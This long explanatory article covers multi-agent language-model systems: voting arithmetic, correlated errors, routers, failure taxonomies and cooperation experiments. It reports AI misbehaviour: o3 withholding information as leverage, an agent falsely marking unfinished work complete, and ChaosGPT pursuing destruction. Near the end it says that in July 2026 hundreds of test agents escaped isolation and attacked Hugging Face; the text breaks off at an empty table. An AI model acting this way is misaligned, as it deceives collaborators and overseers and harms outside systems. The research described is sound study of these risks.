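For each of the three models, the equation wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be the best architecture. The 45% threshold predicted the results better. GPT-5.2, which scored right at 45% on its own, gained three points from the best team, while the two Gemini models started lower and gained 14. All three have the same score on the index of general ability that Kim and colleagues used, so a developer can't tell from a model's general ability whether a team will help. The single agent's success rate on the task is a better guide.

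A model can therefore be strong enough to work alone on one task and still benefit from a team on another. In the study of agent-written tests, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified by itself, which is far above the threshold, so under the rule it would be better not to use a team there. On web research, it was close enough to the threshold that both a single model and a team could be worth trying.

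## Whether different models add more than copies of one

The teams in the equal-compute tests were mostly copies of one model. A team of different models might catch more mistakes, but only if the models fail on different questions and the extra members aren't much weaker than the best one.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

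0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

If three models each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is correct 78.4% of the time. If they always make their mistakes on the same questions, the vote stays at 70%.

Now suppose one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, again with independent mistakes. The weaker pair rescues the strong model on 3.6% of the questions but wrongly outvotes it on 14.4%. The vote therefore scores 79.2%, almost 11 points below the strong model alone. If the strong model's accuracy is p and each partner's is q, the vote beats the strong model only when

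(1 − p)q² > p(1 − q)².

With p at 90%, the partners each have to be right more than 75% of the time.

A system that can identify which model to trust doesn't need models of similar quality. In the same example, at least one of the three models is right on 98.4% of the questions, so choosing perfectly among them would give a score of 98.4%.

Researchers often measure how different models are by comparing their errors in pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that pairs don't determine how a larger group performs. Consider two invented groups of three models, each answering four yes-or-no questions:

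| Question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
| 4 | C | None |

In both groups, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair shares exactly one mistake. But a vote gets three questions right in group 1 and only one in group 2. A perfect chooser gets three right in group 1 and all four in group 2.

### How often models make the same mistake

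Language models share far more mistakes than chance would produce. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

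Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even across companies and architectures. This weakens the case for mixing models, because developers would most want to combine the strongest ones. However, some of the pattern may come from the questions, since the few that strong models still miss probably include many with a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

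*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and that each model repeated them fairly consistently. Neither a vote among copies of one model nor a second company's model would reliably catch such errors. The study is exploratory, and one of its comparisons is based on only 12 questions that both models got wrong.

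In a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A majority vote of 15 models that made independent mistakes would score 95% even if each model were right only 70% of the time, so shared mistakes probably explain much of the vote's poor result.

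At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the group "knows" the answer. That seems too generous, because on a question with four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time.

Chen measured β, the rate at which every model in a group is wrong on the same problem. A system that picks one of the models' answers can't have an accuracy above 1 − β. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 competition math problems, or 5.2%. The best model solved 83.6%, so picking a correct answer whenever any model had one would have added only 11.2 points. An estimate from pairwise correlations put β at about 2%, less than half the actual rate.

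Chen also compared two formats of the same 79 science questions. With multiple choice, at least one model was right on every question. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same ten. Lucky guesses probably hid many of these failures in the multiple-choice format.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if all pairs of models have the same error correlation, a group's error rate can level off above zero no matter how many models are added. A system that writes a new answer can exceed Chen's limit, as ChatGPT and Bard did when they worked out the download time together.

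### Six answers from the best model or one from each of six

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* tested whether mixing different models improves a Mixture-of-Agents. Its variant, Self-MoA, gave the aggregator six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, instead of one answer from each. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 set of user requests, Self-MoA had a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for the mixture and 53.1% for WizardLM alone. Self-MoA and the mixture used the same aggregator and the same number of answers, so the number of answers can't explain the difference between them.

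The paper also tested three small models, one general, one for programming and one for math. The table gives the percentage correct. In the last two rows, the general model is the aggregator.

| System | General knowledge | Reasoning about code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the test, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of 13 mixtures, six answers | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Best model for the test, six answers | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

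On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. Even a mixture of six answers from the math specialist scored about a point lower, probably because the general model, which is weaker at math, combined them. With the specialist as aggregator, the score was 69.8.

This comparison favors copies because it assumes someone knows which specialist suits each test. The paper therefore also compared average scores across the three tests, using six answers from the programming model, the best all-rounder, on every test. Two of the 13 mixtures scored higher, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Because these were the best two of 13, such small gains could easily be due to luck.

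Higher quality and greater diversity among the answers were both associated with better results, but quality had the larger effect on all three tests. On code, an increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in diversity.

Chen found a similar pattern with newer models. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote scored on average ten points below the trio's best member on a hard test and two points below on an easier one.

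The result reversed when Chen limited the pool to six models of similar accuracy. Three answers from a mix of models beat three from the best model alone by an average of 2.7 points. The gain ranged from one to five points across the 60 ways Chen split the data. On competition math, it was two points and not statistically significant. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model. Mixing seems to help a little when the models are about equally good.

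### Averaging forecasts

Forecasting suits mixing better, because a system can average probabilities instead of counting votes. If the error is the squared distance from what happened, then

error of the average = average error − average squared distance from the average forecast.

Suppose two models give an event a 90% and a 50% chance, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 from the 70% average, so the formula subtracts 0.2², or 0.04, and leaves 0.09. The averaged forecast's error can never exceed the average error of its members, but here it is still larger than the first model's.

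*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of forecasts among models. The best division never gave them all to one model. With five forecasts, the best division used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a model with extra training. Grok 4 was third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed most from the others. This is good evidence for mixing models, since the mixed and single-model groups had the same number of forecasts.

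In another forecasting contest, on the success of new ventures, the best model did better alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions and the outcomes. The three best models together reached 0.69, and groups with weaker members did worse. One pair reached 0.77, but the improvement was not statistically significant. However, a user choosing a model before the outcomes were known couldn't have been sure which was best and might have picked a much worse one. Averaging gives some protection against that.

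### Adding copies and generating ideas

A larger team of copies can do worse than a smaller one. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had between one and eight copies of a model discuss exam questions for three rounds. Each copy had its own personality, beliefs and expertise, and read everything the others had written. Teams of models with seven or eight billion parameters did worse as they grew. Teams of models with about 70 billion often improved at first and then declined.

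Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, scored 60.8% on abstract algebra with two copies, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. These scores come from a version of the experiment that padded every conversation to the same length with neutral text, so a longer context alone can't explain the drop from four copies to eight. Li, Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to agents struggling to coordinate and repeating or contradicting one another.

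The exact peak means little, because the test had only 17 questions per subject and three runs. The drop from 72.5% to 64.7% amounts to four answers out of 51. Llama 3.1 70B also broke the pattern in philosophy, getting worse with a few copies and then partly recovering with eight. Token use is more predictable. It grows roughly with the square of the number of copies, because every copy reads the whole conversation.

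A developer who wants varied ideas may not need a team of agents. Encheng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, gave a single agent and a team the same prompts for open-ended tasks, and the single agent produced more varied ideas. The researchers attribute this to the single agent seeing its earlier suggestions and avoiding repeats, whereas agents working in parallel often arrived at the same ideas. Asking one agent for several responses in a single call produced the most variety, with no loss of logical validity. The experiment measured how much the ideas differed in meaning, not whether agents make different mistakes on questions with one right answer.

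### A mixed system on ARC-AGI-2

In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. On 3 February 2026, a system that used three companies' models took the lead on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard with 72.9%. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard, had scored 54.2%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how the system works.

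The system uses three models, but mostly copies of GPT-5.2. For each puzzle, it produces up to 29 candidate solutions: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates reason about the grids as text, some work from an image, and others write a program. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates' reasoning and, as judges, choose two answers or write a new one.

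The different formats helped. Of the 130 public test grids for which all 29 candidates ran, programs solved seven that no other format did, image candidates solved six and text candidates solved two. Seven of the ten image candidates solved a puzzle whose rule is like a magnifying lens, but none of the 11 programs did.

The judges also solved seven more of the 167 public test grids than a vote did. On one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another. The judges found that the candidates differed only in how they treated the edge of the grid, and used their two guesses to cover both possibilities. One of those guesses was the only correct candidate. On another puzzle, all 29 candidates were wrong, but the judges combined parts of several into a correct answer.

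The evidence for using different models is weaker. Claude was the only model to solve several puzzles by reasoning in text, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini complemented each other on images. But three GPT-5.2 judges did better than a mixed panel. Land never ran the whole system with GPT-5.2 alone, partly because each full run cost about $2,400. The comparison with single models also used unequal amounts of compute. Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 52.9%.

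The lead lasted nine days, until the technology site 9to5Google reported on 12 February that an updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model uses more computation for reasoning, had scored 84.6%. Land had expected the gap between such combinations and their best member to narrow as models improved.

### Sending each question to one model

A router is a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well. Usually only that model runs, so routing can take little more computation than a single call, and weak models can't outvote a strong one. But the router has to choose a model before any of them has answered.

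In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models. In a pool of leading models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. Several routers did worse than GPT-5 alone. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from its own set of models.

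Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested a pool of 20 small models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) summarizes the average accuracy:

| How the system chooses a model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each test, with hindsight | 73.1 |
| Any model with the right answer, with hindsight | 91.6 |

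The best router did slightly worse than a simple rule that sends every question in a test to the model that does best on that test. This suggests that routers learn broad patterns, such as which models are good at mathematics, but can't predict which model will solve a particular hard question. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers picked one of those models less than a quarter of the time.

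*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that many of the 21 routing methods it tested reached a similar accuracy, far below that of a perfect router. More training data, larger text encoders and additional training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. The paper suggests letting models begin a task before the router decides, because a partial attempt may reveal difficulties that aren't clear from the question.

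Chen's routers captured almost none of the possible gain with newer models. One router, GPT-5-mini, received a summary of each model's strengths and sent every question to the best single model. Perfect routing isn't a realistic target, though, because its score includes every lucky guess. As with trained controllers, the savings look more useful than the small gain in accuracy.

### Training a team's answers into its members

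A developer can also use a team to improve models that will later work alone. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, repeat three steps:

1. Several models answer a set of training questions together, for example through debate or routing.
2. Each model trains separately on the team's answers.
3. The newly trained models form the next team.

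After up to three rounds, individual models of seven or eight billion parameters had improved by an average of 8.0% over 15 tests, and the teams by 14.9%. Users can then run just one of the trained models, which takes less computation than running the team.

Training every model on the same answers can make the models more alike, which would reduce the benefit of combining them. Feng and colleagues therefore tried a version in which each model also trains on its own answers and those of the strongest model. This version did 4.67% better on average.

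In one experiment with three specialized models and a router, the trained team scored within four points of its average member on every test, so a single model could replace the team with little loss. It is less clear that the models learned their new skills from the collaboration. On school math problems, the original team scored 79.6%, below its members' average of 82.4%, but the members averaged 90.4% after training. They can't have improved this much just by learning to match the original team, so some of the gain probably came from the extra training itself. Feng and colleagues did find that their loop outperformed other methods of evolving models by 7.7% on average, which is some evidence that learning from a team helps.

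## How chains and teams of models fail

Replacing a team of agents with one trained model removes the handovers between them. But that model can still make a mistake at any step, and small error rates add up quickly over a long task.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one failed step ruins the result. The chain then succeeds with probability pⁿ.

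| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A chatbot user would hardly notice an improvement in accuracy from 95% to 99%, but the same improvement at each step of a 20-step task turns a system that usually fails into one that usually works.

A check after each step can make up this difference. If it fixes four in five errors and breaks no correct steps, the success rate per step rises from 95% to 99%, and the success rate of the 20-step chain rises from 36% to 82%. If it also breaks 2% of the correct steps, the rate per step is 97.1% and the chain succeeds only 56% of the time.

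The developer could instead test only the final result and start over if it is wrong. With a perfect test and up to four attempts, the unchecked chain would succeed 83% of the time. This would take about 46 steps on average, so checking each step uses less computation if a check uses less than a step.

Real runs don't follow this formula closely, partly because steps are not independent. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but the agent completes 82% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or about 48% overall. METR's older estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest this kind of mixture. If fatal errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of task length, the model's 50% time horizon would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27.

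Agents can also recover from errors. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents solve a maze together. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly called an open cell a wall. Its partner, Grok 3 mini, pointed out that Gemini's earlier description showed the cell as open. Gemini corrected itself, and the pair continued.

Other errors do no harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of investigative agents, measured how often agents approved a wrong intermediate result. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 66% of its failed runs but also in 14% of its successful ones. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. The formula is therefore better for estimating how much a check helps than for predicting a system's score.

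### Fourteen ways to fail

The formula also leaves out what the errors are. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the errors in traces, the full records of what the agents in a team wrote and did. Expert annotators built a list of failures from 150 traces and revised the definitions until people working separately assigned nearly the same labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model then applied the definitions to 1,642 traces from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev. Its agreement with the human labels was lower but still good, with a kappa of 0.77.

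The table gives each failure's share of all the failures found. One trace can contain several.

| Group | Failure | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeats steps already done | 15.7 |
| | Doesn't recognize when to stop | 12.4 |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8 |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8 |
| | Disobeys its role | 1.5 |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acts differently from its own reasoning | 13.2 |
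| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4 |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2 |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Withholds information | 0.85 |
| Verification (23.5%) | Approves a wrong result | 9.1 |
| | Checks too little or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Ends the task too early | 6.2 |

Many of these failures can also happen with a single agent. AutoGPT's users complained about repeated steps, and a single agent can also misread a task or act against its own reasoning. Failures that require a second agent, such as ignoring its input or withholding information from it, make up less than 3% of the total for those two types combined. The list is a good guide to what goes wrong in teams, but it can't show that a single agent would have avoided these failures. Some of them also tend to occur in the same traces, which is another reason not to treat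 errors as independent.

In one trace, a supervisor agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address as the username. The phone agent read the app's documentation, which required a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and did not tell the supervisor about the requirement. The supervisor did not ask why the login had failed, and the task failed after several more attempts. The phone agent could have prevented this by reporting the requirement.

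Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two systems without changing the model. ChatDev, which simulates a software company, solved 25.0% of a set of small programming tasks. Clearer role prompts, which gave the agent in charge the last word, raised this to 34.4%. A new structure, which sent the work back for changes until the chief technology officer agent confirmed they were complete, raised it to 40.6%. On the easier HumanEval problems, the same structure added only about two points to a score of 89.6%.

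The other system was a team of GPT-4 agents for school math problems. A prompt with a section on checking the answer raised its score from 84.8% to 89.8%. A new structure with a separate verifier scored 85.5%, a gain small enough to be noise.

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from a team's design, not only from the limits of its model. ChatDev's gain of almost 16 points with the same model supports this, though ChatDev still failed on most of the tasks. A structure that sends work back for changes also uses more compute, and Cemri and colleagues did not compare the repaired team with a single agent given the same extra compute.

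Teams can also fail because a model formats its output incorrectly. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, in which a model first recruits a team by listing its members in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, formatting errors caused 57% of the failures on competition math and 53% on MMLU-Pro. The system never produced an answer in those cases, so its score is a poor measure of how well the team reasoned.

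The list also fits some teams better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and keep their contexts private. Cemri and colleagues define repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations in ways that require a shared process, so those categories don't apply to these teams. Such teams also have failures of their own, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability they need.

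### Capable models that don't share

An agent that withholds information may not have recognized that it mattered, and the trace often doesn't show whether it did. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a task in which an agent loses nothing by sharing information and sharing is obviously useful.

Ten copies of one model play the employees of a company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with some of them. Each agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. Every completed task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. All agents are prompted to cooperate and maximize total revenue.

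The best policy is to request everything missing, send everything requested and submit tasks as soon as they are complete. A program that follows it completes 204 tasks. Teams of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, completed 34 on average (17%), while teams of the weaker o3-mini completed 103 (50%).

Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one version, the program sent every useful request and the agents only had to answer. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask and submit. They also tested two fixes, one that added the best policy's three rules to the prompt and one that paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the 204 that the program completed.

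| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated | Rules in the prompt | Payment for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 76.9 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 68.5 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 80.8 | 79.8 |

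o3 asked for and submitted work almost perfectly when it could rely on getting answers, so its problem was sharing. Its written reasoning supports this. Yadav and colleagues found language about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of o3's private thoughts, and none in those of Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of o3's thoughts called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has nothing to bargain for. Payment for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, while the rules helped it less.

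The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling too, because it completed only 17% when the requests were automated. But at baseline it did much better and answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such language. If it were only withholding information, more requests from others should not have made it do worse. Perhaps it could not handle so many automated requests.

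Yadav and colleagues expected rules to help models that execute badly and payments to help those that don't share, but GPT-5-mini, which seemed to have a sharing problem, gained more from the rules. A third change, which hid the agents' revenues and some other information from them, raised o3-mini's output by 29% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. A developer would therefore have to test such changes on each model.

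Across the eight models tested, there was almost no correlation between general ability and performance on this task (0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the stronger ones, did best. But the result shows that a high score on other tests doesn't guarantee cooperation.

### Pairs that each see half a maze

Davidson and colleagues removed the possible motive for holding back by having both agents in a maze succeed or fail together. Each maze is a 6 × 6 grid drawn in text. Each agent gets a copy with question marks in place of about half the cells, and together the two copies contain the whole maze. The agents may talk however they like for up to 50 turns, but they have to agree on every move. Another model then extracts the route from the conversation.

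The score is

(a − b)/a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left from the last valid position. A pair that gets to within two steps of the goal on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone and in pairs of identical copies, with 100 runs per condition. As a baseline, they gave a single agent both half-empty maps. About a third of the models did noticeably worse with two maps than with one complete map, so combining the information is hard in itself. Nearly all of them did worse still when they worked with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially large for several small models trained to imitate larger ones.

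Some of the failures happen because agents misunderstand each other's notation. In one run, a Grok 3 agent gave positions with the row first, while its partner read them with the column first. Neither agent noticed the mismatch at once because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems. An open cell on one map then appeared to be a wall on the other. A single agent with both maps doesn't have to explain its coordinates to a partner.

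When o3 was paired with GPT-4.1-mini, the score depended heavily on which model sent the first message. o3 usually began by describing its whole map and how it numbered the cells, while GPT-4.1-mini began by proposing a move. The pair scored 0.77 when o3 started and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini started, partly because o3 then adopted its partner's looser style. Two copies of o3 scored 0.88, and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39.

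This suggests an inexpensive fix, which is to have a stronger model start the conversation. Davidson and colleagues had o3 write only the opening message, then replaced o3 with a second copy of the weaker model. That one message improved the result substantially, even though o3 had seen only half of the maze. When they brought in o3 after two weak models had talked for several turns, it helped less the longer the two had talked. A developer with a small budget for a strong model should probably use it at the start of a conversation rather than later.

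The mazes isolate communication well, but part of the gap may come from the rules. A pair must agree on one move at a time, while a single agent can plan the whole route and review it once. Davidson and colleagues doubt that the turn limit or the conversation's length explains the gap.

### Two agents on one codebase

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested cooperation on more realistic work. Diyi Yang's estimate of what coding agents lose by sharing work comes from this study. Its 652 tasks are built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect overlapping code. The agents work on separate copies of the program and can message each other at any time. The scaffold then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both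 features.

Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

When agents could message each other, most models had fewer merge conflicts, but the success rate did not change significantly. Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. In one case, they agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Files can merge without a conflict despite this kind of mistake, for example when one stores parcel weights in grams and another charges as if they were in kilograms.

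An early plan seems to help agents avoid merge conflicts. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% of the others. Agents also mentioned specific line numbers more often in runs without conflicts. These are correlations, so an agent that understands the task better may simply write better plans.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange what they needed, for example when a direct question got no answer. Stanford HAI quotes an exchange in which one agent warned that the merge would fail if its partner added a certain section to its own copy. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the other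 agent's part.

Larger teams did worse. On 46 of the easier tasks, the success rate was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The formula for chains predicts some of this drop, if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. A rate of 68.6% for two features corresponds to 83% for each, which would give 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates are lower, so coordination probably became harder as well, though this was a small experiment.

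Khatua and colleagues recommend training agents to coordinate, but working in separate copies of the code may matter as much as the lack of social intelligence that Yang blames. An agent could not open its partner's code to check for a promised change, as human programmers usually can. Khatua and colleagues also suggest that agents paste the exact interface they have agreed on into a message and test the combined code before they finish. These precautions would help even agents with better social skills.

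### What an average score hides

A user can't tell from an average success rate whether a system will succeed on the same task tomorrow. For example, two agents could each average 60% over 100 tasks, one by always solving the same 60 and the other by having a 60% chance on every task.

| Agent | Average | Succeeds in all five runs | Succeeds at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 60% |
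| Y | 60% | 8% | 99% |

A user can learn which tasks to give X and rely on it for those. Y is nearly useless without a way to recognize its failures, but with a reliable test and five attempts it solves almost everything. Researchers can tell the two apart only by running each task several times and reporting its results separately.

The cooperation experiments show how much results can vary between runs. In five runs of the information-sharing game, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 161 completed tasks, with a 95% margin of error of 2.9. For DeepSeek-R1, Yadav and colleagues report 93.5 ± 8.7 in their main results but 84.4 ± 31.4 for the same setup in an appendix, so a single run could have given a very different impression of that team. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that methods which learn how to connect a team's agents can also settle on different arrangements, depending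 on the training data and chance.

An average also counts all failures equally, but a wrong result presented as finished does more damage than a reported failure. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program from ChatDev that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but had bugs when it ran because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting experiment in which agents late in a chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case from the same experiment, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and the final forecast would not have shown the user that the agents had disagreed.

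A false report can mislead other agents too. In one of the coding tasks, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later marked it complete. Its partner relied on the report, but the check was missing after the merge.

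## What autonomy adds to the risk

When two coding agents misunderstand each other, they usually produce a program that fails its tests. The same mistake does more harm if the agents can send email, spend money or change a live server, because it may take effect before anyone looks at it.

Some researchers think language models become considerably more dangerous when they run in loops, use tools and work in teams. Others think agents built from language models are safer than other kinds of AI agent, because they write their plans in words that people can read. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company's servers during a test, and the investigation produced evidence for both views.

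### The case for worry

An agent that makes up a bank account number may send money to that account, while a chatbot making the same mistake only writes a wrong sentence. A scaffold can let the model try again after a failed answer, but it can't reverse a payment.

A scaffold can also give a model abilities that earlier tests missed. Developers test a model before releasing it, and users may then give it a better memory, more tools or hundreds of copies of itself. If the harness in a safety test limited a model as much as ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness limited GPT-6 Astra, the test could badly underestimate how well the model can break into computers.

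Large numbers of agents can act faster than people can review their work, and it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result. Suppose a travel company's agent books 400 hotel rooms by mistake after a misleading reply from the hotel's agent. The travel company, the hotel, the developer of the model and the author of the scaffold could each blame one of the others.

ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT that a user told in 2023 to destroy humanity, is an early example of an agent with a harmful goal and little ability. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and saved a note about it. It started a helper agent that ran on GPT-3.5 to research weapons, but the helper refused, and ChaosGPT could not persuade it. It also posted threats on Twitter, which later suspended the account. ChaosGPT attracted attention but did not obtain any weapons.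 It showed that a scaffold would pursue a catastrophic goal if a user typed one in, so the main protection was the agent's limited ability.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, look at dangers that arise between agents. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together.
- In conflict, agents have different goals and reach an outcome that is worse than one they could have agreed on, such as using up a shared resource.
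- In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the trained copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while untrained copies failed in two. The experiment was designed in a way that made failure very likely, but it shows why testing each agent separately isn't enough, since each copy had learned a rule that was correct in its own country.

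Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models communicate better. The o3 teams that withheld information from one another despite instructions to cooperate give some reason to doubt this. Conflict and collusion could get worse with more capable models, because those problems come from the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues deliberately say little about the benefits of teams, such as backup when one agent fails, so we can't conclude from their work whether teams are more dangerous on balance.

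### The case for readable agents

People can read Reflexion's written notes, unlike a model's weights. Shinn and colleagues suggested monitoring these notes to check an agent's intentions before it uses a tool.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a broader argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), comparing language agents with agents that learn their goals from rewards. The developer of a reward-trained agent might reward the wrong thing, or the agent might learn a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards in training. A language agent instead gets its goal as a sentence, which the model already understands well. The scaffold also stores the agent's goals, memories and plans as text, so people can read them and predict what the agent will do, much as they would predict a person's actions from the person's beliefs and desires.

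The argument assumes that the text reflects what actually drives the agent's behavior, and that the underlying model has no strong tendencies that override the stated goal. Both assumptions were fairly plausible for the agents of early 2023. Developers have since trained models heavily with rewards for completing tasks, which brings back the problem that language agents were supposed to avoid.

### The attack on Hugging Face

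In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of a model's ability to break into software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specific weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

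METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents found one another through an internal service for installing software, which they turned into a message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in about five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website that HuggingGPT used. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

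OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report show that the trouble began two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
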